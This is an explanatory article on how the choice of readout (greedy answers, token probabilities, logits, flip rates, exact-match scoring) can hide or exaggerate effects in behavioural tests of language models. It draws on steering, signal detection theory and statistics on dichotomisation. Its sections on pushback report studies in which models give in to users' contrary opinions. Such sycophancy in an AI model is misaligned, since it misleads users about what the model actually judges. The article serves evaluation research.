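# Instrument sensitivity as a confound in behavioural tests of AI systems

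## How a behavioural test turns a model's output into a score

In a behavioural test of an AI system, researchers put the system in a situation, record what it does, and infer something the record does not show directly, such as a skill, a bias or the effect of a change to the prompt. They use such tests to compare language models, check them for dangerous abilities before release, and find out whether an intervention on a model has worked. The quantity recorded on each trial is the test's readout, such as a yes or no, a probability, or a grade from another model. Instrument sensitivity is how small an effect the test can reliably distinguish from no effect, and it depends heavily on the choice of readout.

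Suppose two teams test whether a customer-service model that answers refund requests with "yes" or "no" is more lenient with loyal customers. Both use the same 200 requests, all outside the shop's refund policy, and run each with and without a sentence in which the customer mentions having shopped there for ten years. One team records the model's most probable answer, which is "no" for every request in both versions, and reports that loyalty makes no difference. The other team records the probability of "yes". Adding the sentence raises it from about 20% to about 35% on every request, so this team reports a clear effect.

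Both sets of records are accurate. The confound is that the verdict depends on both the effect and the instrument. The instrument can also make an effect look larger than it is. If the model had started at 45%, the same push would have turned every "no" into a "yes", and the team with the yes-or-no record would have announced a total success. Until the reader knows how the instrument responds, a null result is weak evidence that an effect is absent, and a complete success is weak evidence that the effect is large. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) makes the point about physiological recordings: "failure of the measurement and absence of the effect produce the same number".

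The added sentence is an intervention, a deliberate change whose effects the test is meant to measure. The simplest kind is a change to the prompt. Another is steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes internally) as it runs. If h is the activation vector at some layer, steering replaces it with h + αv, where v is a direction that the experimenter associates with a concept or trait and α sets the dose. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that show the trait and subtract the average over prompts that don't. Steering doesn't change the trained weights. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) lists several names for its variants, including representation engineering, activation engineering, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention. Because the experimenter chooses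 α, an effect that is undetectable at one dose may be obvious at another.

### From activations to a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write a benchmark score as a set of nested functions:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the set of questions, P the prompt, I the procedure that gets an output from the model m, E the extraction and scoring of the answer, and A the averaging. The formula does not show the several further steps that take place inside the model before any text appears.

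A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the prompt through a stack of layers, and the last layer's activation vector at the final position, x, determines the next token. A fixed matrix W converts x into a vector of logits, z = Wx, which contains one raw score for every token in the vocabulary.

This step can discard much of the information in x. If a test offers four answers, the choice depends only on the differences between their four logits, and only three of those differences are independent. Any part of x that lies outside the three corresponding directions cannot directly affect the choice. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured this loss in five speech models, which had to say whether a speaker in a recording sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral.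 Across two collections of recordings, the models' own answers were right 47.4% of the time on average. A linear probe, here a simple classifier trained on x, was right 75.2% of the time. The largest gap was in Phi-4-MM, which answered 27.9% correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best rule that the researchers could fit to its answer logits reached 35.4%, while the probe reached 72.2%.

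A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions, and swapped the emotion-carrying directions outside the answer logits from one to the other. This changed the model's answers at most about two percentage points more often than a random swap of the same dimension did.

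Interpretability researchers use "probe" for a classifier or direction used to read activations, while many evaluators use it for a question put to the model. Ferrara uses both meanings, calling a battery of questions "introspective probes" and a classifier a linear probe. From here on, "probe" refers only to the kind used to read activations, and "test" refers to a question put to a model.

The next step turns logits into probabilities:

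p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Converting logits to probabilities loses only their overall level, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two possible answers, the probability of "yes" depends only on the margin m = z_yes − z_no, and is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In the refund example, the margin went from −1.39 to −0.62. Some tests then rescale the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one, which hides how much probability went to other replies, such as a refusal or "it depends".

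Answers that run to several tokens need another scoring rule. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) scores each option by the average log-probability of its tokens. The gap between the two highest scores is a graded measure, so it can register changes too small to alter the model's answer. Recording only which option scores highest is coarser, and recording only whether that option is right (1) or wrong (0) is coarser still.

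The model then has to emit an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and discards the rest of the distribution. One refund team lost its effect at this step, because −1.39 and −0.62 are both below zero and so both give "no". Peng and Nuchged found a real case of this, in which one intervention in the middle layers of a model called Qwen2-Audio shifted the answer logits towards the intended emotion by 0.190 relative to a random control but rarely changed the emitted answer. Sampling instead draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. The probabilities then show up only in the proportions over many draws, because a single "no" is unremarkable whether the probability of "yes" is 20% or 35%.

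Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final probability then depends on that text too. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, tested how this affects retail predictions, such as whether a shopper will redeem a coupon. They kept the model and the facts in the prompt fixed, and read the probability of "yes" either straight away or after the model had written a short rationale. The direct reading ranked shoppers more accurately in 12 of 13 comparisons, by up to 14.5 points on a scale (the AUC) where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Evidence that the rationale leaves out or distorts is hard to recover afterwards. The gap was widest in models that the researchers had fine-tuned for this kind of task, and it reversed for an untuned model on one of the four tasks.

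Experimenters often have no choice of readout, because the vendor decides what to expose. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tabulated access to log-probabilities for closed models released up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, compared with twenty for GPT-4o. A researcher can still ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this takes many passes where reading a probability takes one, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes. Models in one table may also not have had the same test. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical reasoning, scores specialised models from token probabilities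 and frontier models from the labels they write, and states that the two groups "are measured with different instruments".

After a model produces text, a program has to find the answer in it, and any answer it fails to match earns no credit. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found the most extreme failures in this step and in the generation settings. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on one benchmark when the program required an exact match and 80.0% on the same outputs when only the beginning had to match. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on another because the benchmark allowed five tokens per answer and the service rejected any request for fewer than 16. Every request failed, and the 0.3% came from stray letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Smaller losses are also common. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest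 built on linguistics olympiad problems, more lenient parsing raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

Scoring an answer discards more information. A rule may give one point for a fully correct answer and zero otherwise, so an answer with two of three choices correct scores the same as gibberish. Researchers usually have another language model judge open-ended replies. If the judge returns only "true" or "false", its verdict leaves out how uncertain the judgement was, which adds a second coarse readout to the first.

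The last step is to average the results over all items, which hides which items changed and in which direction. Berriche and colleagues ran Primus-Merged on 500 questions under two decoding settings. The scores differed by 40 percentage points, or about 200 questions, but 274 questions changed between right and wrong. Roughly 237 must therefore have changed in one direction and 37 in the other. The score also depends on which answers are counted in the denominator. On one task, Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark's official scoring rule ignored unreadable answers, so the model's score was 100%. Counted over all the questions, it was 0.2%.

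### Four faults behind a misleading score

A score from this chain can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing, the readout responds to unrelated disturbances, there are too few trials, or the readout is too insensitive to detect the effect. People easily confuse these faults, and fixing one usually does nothing to fix the others.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes this definition from psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be observed directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that AI capabilities cannot be observed directly either, and that anyone who reads a benchmark score as evidence of a capability has already assumed a theory of what that capability is. A sensitive and perfectly repeatable test can still be invalid. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examines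 experiments in which an intervention on language-related activations raised models' accuracy on mathematics problems posed in several languages. The gains were concentrated where the models had stopped replying in the language of the question. The intervention that maximised accuracy made performance worse when answers had to be both correct and in the requested language.

Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, separates validity from coarseness in one experiment. Shin compared two evaluators, a small purpose-built auditor and a frontier model acting as judge, on 720 replies, half of them written under prompts meant to induce traits such as sycophancy. One set of labels marked the replies written under an inducing prompt, and another marked the replies that actually showed the trait. Only 61% of the replies to inducing prompts did. Switching between the two sets of labels changed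 the gap between the evaluators by roughly 20 AUC points, whether they gave yes-or-no verdicts or continuous scores. Scoring more finely could not determine which set of labels was the right target.

Specificity is whether a readout changes only in response to the effect being tested. For the refund team that recorded probabilities, any extra sentence may make the model more lenient, even one about the weather. The team needs a matched control that replaces the sentence about loyalty with an irrelevant one of the same length. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a steering study that tried to make Hindi a model's default language, included controls of this kind. One was a baseline perturbation, tuned to change the overall spread of the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount as the real intervention. It scored 0.32 on the measure of success, against 0.78 for the real intervention. Without that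 control, a reader could not tell how much of the 0.78 came from generic disturbance. Psychologists would treat much of this as discriminant validity, but specificity deserves its own name because graded readouts are especially likely to lack it. A scale fine enough to register a small effect also registers small disturbances.

The most familiar fault is noise from too few trials. If a model is right half the time, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a real difference of two points will often vanish or change sign. Even MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, has this problem. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared neighbouring models in its top ten and found that four of the nine gaps were too small for a benchmark of that size to detect with the conventional 80% probability. Some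 noise remains even with greedy decoding, because rounding errors differ between computers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of up to 9% in one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics across 12 hardware and batch-size settings.

Noise does limit sensitivity, since it raises the smallest effect that a test can detect. But more trials reduce noise, and they do not repair a coarse readout. If the refund team with the yes-or-no record collected 20,000 requests like the first 200, it would have 20,000 answers of "no" and a very narrow error bar around zero. Only a finer readout, or cases in which the model is closer to changing its answer, would help. A positive control, a condition in which an effect is known to be present, can reveal that a test has this problem. (Jo and Wilson use "sensitivity"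 for something else, a model's tendency to change its answers when the wording of a question changes.)

In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Ihle and Bynke compare a benchmark's limited range to that of a thermometer that stops at 40 degrees and so cannot distinguish 45 from 60. If every question is too hard for two models, both score near zero however much they differ, and if every question is too easy, both score near 100%. Their calculation of this loss of sensitivity builds on Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k. The score s then follows an S-shaped curve, s = σ(k(C − D)), which is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends. The curve's steepness is k·s(1 − s), so a given amount of noise in the score produces an uncertainty in capability proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)).

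The same amount of noise in a score produces about five times as much uncertainty in estimated capability at a score of 95% as at 50%. In the worked example in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has an estimated capability of 161.6 ± 0.75 on Epoch AI's index. At 95%, the estimate is 176 ± 4. Ihle and Bynke advise against taking the exact figures seriously, because the calculation assumes constant noise and real scores vary less near the ends of the range. The error bar on capability still widens towards the ends as long as the noise shrinks more slowly than the slope of the curve relating score to capability.

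Tests of interventions also have limited ranges, and the change they can detect depends on the operating point, which is the probability the model gives the target answer before the intervention. When that probability is already close to 0% (the floor) or 100% (the ceiling), even a direct measure of it can barely move in one direction. A yes-or-no record under greedy decoding has a far narrower range, because it changes only when the probability crosses 50%.

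## How thresholds hide or exaggerate a graded effect

If the margin m is the logit of "yes" minus that of "no", the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0025 at a margin of −6. A small change in the margin therefore changes the probability about a hundred times as much at 0 as at −6.

Suppose a sentence in the prompt adds 2 to the refund model's margin. If a request's margin starts at −6, it rises to −4 and the probability of "yes" goes from 0.25% to 1.8%, but greedy decoding returns "no" both times. If the margin starts at −1, it rises to +1, the probability goes from 27% to 73%, and the answer changes to "yes". A team whose requests all start at −6 will report that the sentence has no effect, while a team whose requests all start at −1 will report that it works every time. The threshold can also exaggerate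 a tiny effect. If every request starts at −0.1, adding 0.2 to the margin raises the probability only from 47.5% to 52.5%, but every recorded answer still changes from "no" to "yes".

Real test sets mix items with many different starting margins. Researchers often summarise the outcome as a flip rate, the share of trials on which the recorded answer changes under the intervention. If the intervention adds the same amount δ to every margin, an answer flips only when its starting margin lies between −δ and 0:

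flip rate = share of items with −δ < m < 0

So the flip rate depends on both δ and how many items lie just below the boundary. If the starting margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a push of 1 flips 7% of the answers. With a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same push flips 68%.

Sampling softens the threshold. It works as if the model added random noise to the margin and answered "yes" whenever the total was above zero, so the share of "yes" answers over many draws follows the curve. The temperature, which divides every logit before sampling, changes how steep the curve is. At temperature 2, the margins −6 and −4 become −3 and −2, and the same sentence raises the share of "yes" from 4.7% to 11.9%. That is more than four times the gain at temperature 1, although nothing inside the model has changed.

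Peng and Nuchged copied activations from a recording with a different emotion into Qwen2-Audio. Copying at layer 20 raised the copied emotion's answer logit by 0.190 relative to the average of the other three options, and copying at layer 24 raised it by 0.312. The model switched to the copied emotion only 1.4 percentage points more often than under a random copy at layer 20, and 1.1 points more often at layer 24, so the larger logit gain did not produce more switches. To be chosen, the copied emotion has to overtake the leading option, and a gain against the average of the other three may barely narrow that gap.

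The flip rate did not conceal a large effect in this case. Even in an evenly balanced two-way choice, a logit shift of 0.190 would move the probability only from 50% to 54.7%. The logits add evidence that the copied information reaches the answer stage and points in the right direction, which the answers alone barely show.

### Equal on which scale?

Whether the extra sentence had "the same effect" on the two refund requests depends on the scale used to measure the effect. The last row of the table shows how many sampled answers per condition a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

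| Measure | Margin from −6 to −4 | Margin from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin | +2 | +2 |
| Change in probability | +1.6 points | +46 points |
| Probability after ÷ before | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Greedy answer | "no", then "no" | "no", then "yes" |
| Samples needed per condition | about 660 | about 15 |

The two effects are equal in margin. The one in the middle is thirty times larger in percentage points, but the one near the floor is larger as a ratio.

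Psychologists met this problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered an imaginary experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two study conditions, and the chance of a correct answer falls further in one condition than in the other. Researchers call this an interaction because the effect of the delay depends on the condition. Whether people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible rising curves for this relationship. Under two of them, people forgot faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under the third, they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, they forgot faster in the condition with the smaller drop.

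An interaction survives every rescaling that preserves order only if it crosses over, meaning that the order of the conditions changes. If loyalty made the refund model more lenient on small requests and less lenient on large ones, the interaction would remain on any such scale. If loyalty made the model more lenient on both, but by different amounts, the comparison between those amounts would depend on the scale. Loftus shows that knowing the curve is S-shaped doesn't solve this problem, because such a curve bends one way at the bottom and the other way at the top. The curve from margin to probability is S-shaped, but its formula is known, so an experimenter with access to the logits can convert one scale into the other.

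Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. Over 100 kilometres, the same 10 km/h increase saves a driver 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h. They treat floor and ceiling effects as one visible case of a more general problem, which can occur well away from either end of a scale. When they examined citations, textbooks and articles and questioned psychologists, they found that most of the field was still unaware of Loftus's point after 33 years. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, make a stronger claim about experiments that cross two factors with two levels each. They argue that nobody can ever interpret the smallest of the three effects such experiments yield, one for each factor and one for their interaction.

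The margin is arguably the natural scale for some interventions on language models. Since z = Wx, adding αv to the last layer's activation vector x changes the margin by α(w_yes − w_no)·v, whatever the starting margin, where w_yes and w_no are the rows of W for the two answers. This argument is weaker for steering at earlier layers and for changes to the prompt, because their effects pass through many nonlinear steps before reaching the margin. The margin may also be the wrong scale for a practical decision. If the refund model samples its answers, the move from 0.25% to 1.8% means about 15,500 extra refunds per million requests, but if it decodes greedily, the same move causes no extra refunds. Exact-match scoring of long answers adds another nonlinearity, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer score zero.

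In one medical study, the ranking of models depended on the scale used. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide a probability between two patients competing for treatment. Person A always had a slightly better chance of success, for example 85% against 82.5%. The models then saw one more sentence, such as "Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." The researchers counted a flip when the probability for Person B rose from at most 50% to above 50%.

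DeepSeek V4 Flash's mean shift towards Person B in response to the sentence about caregiving was the largest for any model and any attribute in the main experiment, but its flip rate was only 0.19. GPT-5-mini shifted less on average but had a flip rate of 0.81. Gibson and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to DeepSeek's starting point, which was further below 50% in some versions of the scenario, so even a large shift did not always take it past 50%. The flip rate also missed shifts towards Person A because it counted only switches to Person B. When the sentence described Person B as an older adult, models tended to shift towards Person A, but the flip rate stayed at zero.

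The models wrote these probabilities in their responses, and they may differ from the models' token probabilities. The two summaries are still useful for different purposes. The prompt said that the system would treat the higher probability as the model's recommendation, so GPT-5-mini would have changed more decisions on these patients. But that flip rate is a poor guide for a pair of patients with a different clinical gap, because forecasting a flip requires knowing the starting probability and the size of the shift.

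### Pushback near a model's own boundary

Tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user's view, usually report one flip rate per model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) examined what goes into that rate. They used a protocol called SycoLens to run about 760,000 replayed conversations on eleven frontier models. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, a line of pushback from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control omits only the pushback. The effect of the pushback is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it.

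Most of the replays used 240 short moral stories, and the model had to call an action in each one wrong or acceptable. To find the operating point, Huang and Zhang first asked each model about each story 21 times. If at least four answers gave the less common verdict, they counted the story as near that model's decision boundary. If all 21 agreed, they treated the model as certain about that story.

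The user's opinion had a far larger effect on stories near the model's boundary than on stories where the model was certain. Across a panel of ten models, the difference was 39.7 percentage points when the user claimed to be "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, and 36.5 points when the user said "I don't think your answer is right". Anthropic's Sonnet 5 changed its answers 25.5 points more often than in the control overall, but 91.7 points more often on stories near its boundary and 17.5 points more often on stories where it was certain. The 91.7-point figure has a wide interval, from 78.3 to 100, because only ten stories lay near Sonnet 5's boundary. One model, Opus 5, showed no effect at any operating point.

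The overall figure of 25.5 is an average, so it depends on the mix of stories. Sonnet 5 would score about 55 on a test with equal numbers of stories near the boundary and stories it was certain about, with no change in the model. Each model was certain about most of the stories. Although the effects on these stories were smaller than those near the boundary, together they made up about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most.

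These results fit two explanations. The pushback may shift every margin by the same amount and flip more answers where the margin is small, as the curve predicts, or a model may give the user's opinion more weight when its own view is unsettled. Both explanations predict larger effects near the boundary, and the data cannot establish which is right because Huang and Zhang recorded the answers of closed models, without logits. The pushback moved both groups of stories in the same direction by different amounts, which is the kind of interaction that Loftus showed to be ambiguous. Separating the explanations would require models whose margins the experimenter can read.

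### The cost in trials

Sampling can recover a small change in probability, but near the floor it is expensive. To tell two probabilities p₁ and p₂ apart, a team needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

samples in each condition. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 0.2% against 0.3%, the formula gives about 39,000 samples per condition. On the margin scale, that difference is a push of 0.41. The same push starting from 50% would raise the probability to 60%, and about 380 samples per condition would be enough to detect it.

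For small pushes, the required number is roughly 15.7/(δ²p(1 − p)). Halving the push quadruples this number at any baseline, and lowering the baseline from 50% to 1% multiplies it by about 25.

Statisticians know the underlying problem as dichotomisation, the practice of cutting a graded variable in two. Suppose that a variable follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and that an intervention shifts it by a small amount δ. An experimenter who records only whether the value exceeds a threshold z sees the share above the threshold change by about φ(z)δ, where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the threshold. If p is the share above the threshold beforehand, a yes-or-no record has variance p(1 − p). Its squared ratio of signal to noise is therefore φ(z)²δ²/(p(1 − p)), against δ² for the full values. Dividing one by the other gives the efficiency of the coarse record:

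efficiency = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

At a baseline of 50%, 100 yes-or-no records carry as much information about the shift as 64 graded values. At a baseline of 10%, they carry as much as 34 graded values, and at 1%, only about 7, so the experimenter needs about 14 times as many trials as with graded values.

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, worked out the loss for studies that correlate two variables. Cutting one of them at its mean reduces the statistical power by as much as discarding 38% of the cases, and cutting both is like discarding 60%. The loss grows as the cut moves away from the mean. (Cohen's abstract puts the variance that survives one cut at 0.647 of the original. The exact value is 2/π, or 0.637, and its square is the 0.405 that Cohen gives for two cuts, so 0.647 looks like a misprint.)

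*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) notes that a considerable methodological literature firmly favours analysing the original values, but researchers often split them into groups anyway. People were still arguing about this in February 2026, in the comments on a blog post titled *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*. The usual defence of splitting is that real data may not follow a normal distribution. In reply, a commenter who had co-written a new paper on the subject said that a rank test, which uses only the order of the values, keeps about 95% of the efficiency of a standard test on normal data. An analyst who distrusts the exact values can therefore use their order and lose very little efficiency.

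The formula may understate how much a graded readout saves in tests of language models. In a medical trial, a patient's blood pressure varies from day to day, and recording it precisely does not remove that variation. A language model's probability for a given prompt has almost no such noise apart from rounding, so one reading replaces the thousands of samples needed to estimate it. Items still differ from one another, but comparing each item with its own control removes much of that variation too.

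The probabilities a model writes down vary from run to run, but measuring a shift in them can still require far fewer runs than measuring a flip rate. Gibson and colleagues ran each version of their scenario 20 times. From a pilot, they calculated that 20 runs would let them estimate the mean shift for the most responsive attributes to within about 0.010 to 0.014 on the probability scale. A flip rate of 10 in 20 would have had a confidence interval from 30% to 70%. They therefore designed the study around the mean shift and judged that precise flip rates for each version would need an impractical number of runs.

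### Counts of zero

Near the floor, the most common result is that the behaviour never occurs. If it has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. A team that sees no "yes" in 300 samples can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

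With few trials, the upper limit on the probability of an unseen answer is high. Huang and Zhang note that 21 agreeing answers are consistent with a minority answer that has a probability of up to 13%. (The rule of three gives 14%, because it slightly overstates the limit in small samples.) A probability of 13% corresponds to a margin of −1.9, so a push of 2 would flip an answer on which all 21 draws had agreed. Some of the stories on which a model looked certain may have been this close to the boundary, which would help explain why pushback still changed its answers.

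Comparing two zeros is even less informative. Suppose that an intervention moves the margin from −12 to −7. The same shift would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 99.3% if the answer were evenly balanced, but here it raises it only to 0.09%. A team that draws 300 samples in each condition will see no "yes" in either about three times out of four. The earlier shift from −6 to −4 is easier to notice but can still fail to reach statistical significance. With 200 samples per condition, the average number of "yes" answers rises from 0.5 to 3.6. A typical result is 0 against 4, which has a p-value of 0.12 on the standard exact test. Refusal tests have the same problem at the top of the scale, when a model refuses almost every request.

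OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates how a near-zero count can depend on the model's distance from the boundary between verdicts. In SycoLens, Astra changed 2 of 24,000 answers when the conversation contained its own first answer to the story, which was the verdict it usually gave. Huang and Zhang also ran replays containing a verdict that Astra had given in only a minority of its draws. In the free-reply format, asking "Are you sure?" then changed 8 of 44 answers. That result is tentative, since the interval for the difference from the control runs from 0 to 37.5 points, and in most models a change away from a minority verdict partly reflects a return to the usual one. But Astra almost never made that change without being challenged. The count of 2 in 24,000 is weak evidence about Astra's behaviour close to the boundary, because it was measured far from it.

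### A habit of saying "no"

A model's operating point depends partly on the item and partly on the model's general preference for one answer. Suppose a model has to say whether a text contains a feature. The feature's presence adds 1 to the margin, its absence subtracts 1, and a standing bias towards "no" subtracts 4, so the margin is −3 when the feature is present and −5 when it is absent. Greedy decoding returns "no" every time, so the model scores 50% on a balanced test, the same as guessing, even though its margins separate the two kinds of text perfectly.

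Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these two things separately. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of "yes" when the feature is present, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of "yes" when it is absent. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the standard formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model discriminates between the two cases. Textbooks call it sensitivity, but it is a property of the tested model and has nothing to do with the sensitivity of the test. The second, c, is the criterion, and a positive value means a reluctance to say "yes".

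A model with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias says "yes" in 77% of the cases where the feature is present and 23% of those where it is absent, so its accuracy on a balanced test is 77%. With a criterion of 2, the rates fall to 11% and 0.3%, and the accuracy drops to 55%. With a criterion of 3, the model detects about one case in a hundred. Its ability to discriminate is the same throughout, but someone reading the last result would probably conclude that it cannot do the task. If the model never says "yes", z has no finite value and d′ cannot be calculated, so the experimenter needs the logits or some way of moving the criterion.

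Models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. On When2Call, a benchmark of whether a model calls tools at the right times, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

To compare such habits across models, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much each action would help, from −3 to +3. They fitted each model's rate of "yes" with the same S-shaped curve as before. The curve's steepness gives the model's discrimination, and the score at which it crosses 50% gives the criterion. They could estimate the criterion well for 21 models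 answering without step-by-step reasoning. Of these, 18 were reluctant to say "yes", and nine of the 21 said it less than half the time even for the most helpful actions.

Some of this reluctance was a preference for answering "no". Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the model should act. The preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models they tested this way. The other twelve were still cautious about acting after the researchers accounted for this preference.

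An intervention can move the criterion and leave discrimination roughly where it was. Dong and colleagues steered four models towards "yes" and then trained each original model to imitate its steered copy. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point fell from +2.33 to −2.11, so a model that had needed strong evidence to say "yes" now said it on weak evidence or none. The steepness of its curve did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55), and its accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. A team that counted only "yes" answers would have seen a large change, while one that looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the training slightly improved the model's understanding. Statistical tests could tightly bound the change in discrimination for two of the four models, but Qwen3-8B was not one of them, so the evidence that its discrimination stayed the same is weaker.

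Whether such a shift helps depends on how readily the model already used tools. When Dong and colleagues tested the retrained models on other benchmarks, balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where the model had used tools too rarely. Mistral-24B already used tools on nearly all the When2Tool examples that called for them, so its hit rate had little room to rise. The shift could do little except add false alarms, and the model's accuracy fell by about ten points.

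A standing preference can also hide a model's ability to discriminate when there are more than two answers. Peng and Nuchged averaged the probability that each speech model gave to each of four emotions over a whole set of recordings, without using the correct labels. They then raised the logits of emotions with low averages and lowered those of emotions with high averages. This correction assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were in these recordings. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by 1.0 to 13.9 percentage points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 52.7% to 66.6%. The correction added no new information about any recording, so the extra correct answers came from evidence already in the logits.

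A bias can also change during the test, and then subtracting the control does not remove it. Huang and Zhang asked for the second verdict in several formats. The yes-or-no format had two versions, "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?", to which a consistent model gives opposite answers. Without pushback, the models had little preference for "yes" or "no". Under pressure, their preference shifted significantly towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, and towards "yes" in nine. The largest shift, in Sonnet 4.6, was 26.4 points. A benchmark that used only one of the two questions would misestimate sycophancy by half of that, about 13 points.

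The format also changed how the models ranked. In free replies, the ranking of models by how much they gave in to an opposing opinion had almost no correlation with the ranking by how much they gave in to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" (−0.01 on average). With the yes-or-no questions, the correlation rose to 0.65. It was 0.34 when Huang and Zhang used only the phrasing in which a changed verdict means answering "yes", which prevented the drift towards "no" from inflating the result. Rankings based on opinions were fairly stable across formats, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. For challenges, the correlations were only 0.30 to 0.63, so a table of the models most easily moved by a challenge would depend heavily on how the experimenter asked for the answer.

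## Sudden abilities and erased knowledge: verdicts that changed with the measure

In 2022, plots of benchmark scores against model size seemed to show language models acquiring some skills suddenly. On tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, small models scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous skill might appear the same way.

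Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, so the expected accuracy is p^L. For an answer of five tokens:

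| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, while exact match stays near zero until p is well past 0.5 and then climbs steeply. At p = 0.3, a team with 200 test questions has a 61% chance of recording no correct answers, even though the model gets 30% of the tokens right.

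To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the average loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of the number of parameters N. If −ln p = (c/N)^a, the exact-match accuracy on an L-token answer is exp(−L(c/N)^a). This curve is smooth, and its lower part is the long flat stretch before the apparent jump. On the usual logarithmic axis for N, the curve has the same shape for every L, but a longer answer shifts it towards models L^(1/a) times larger. If a were 0.5, reaching the same accuracy on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer would take a model 25 times larger.

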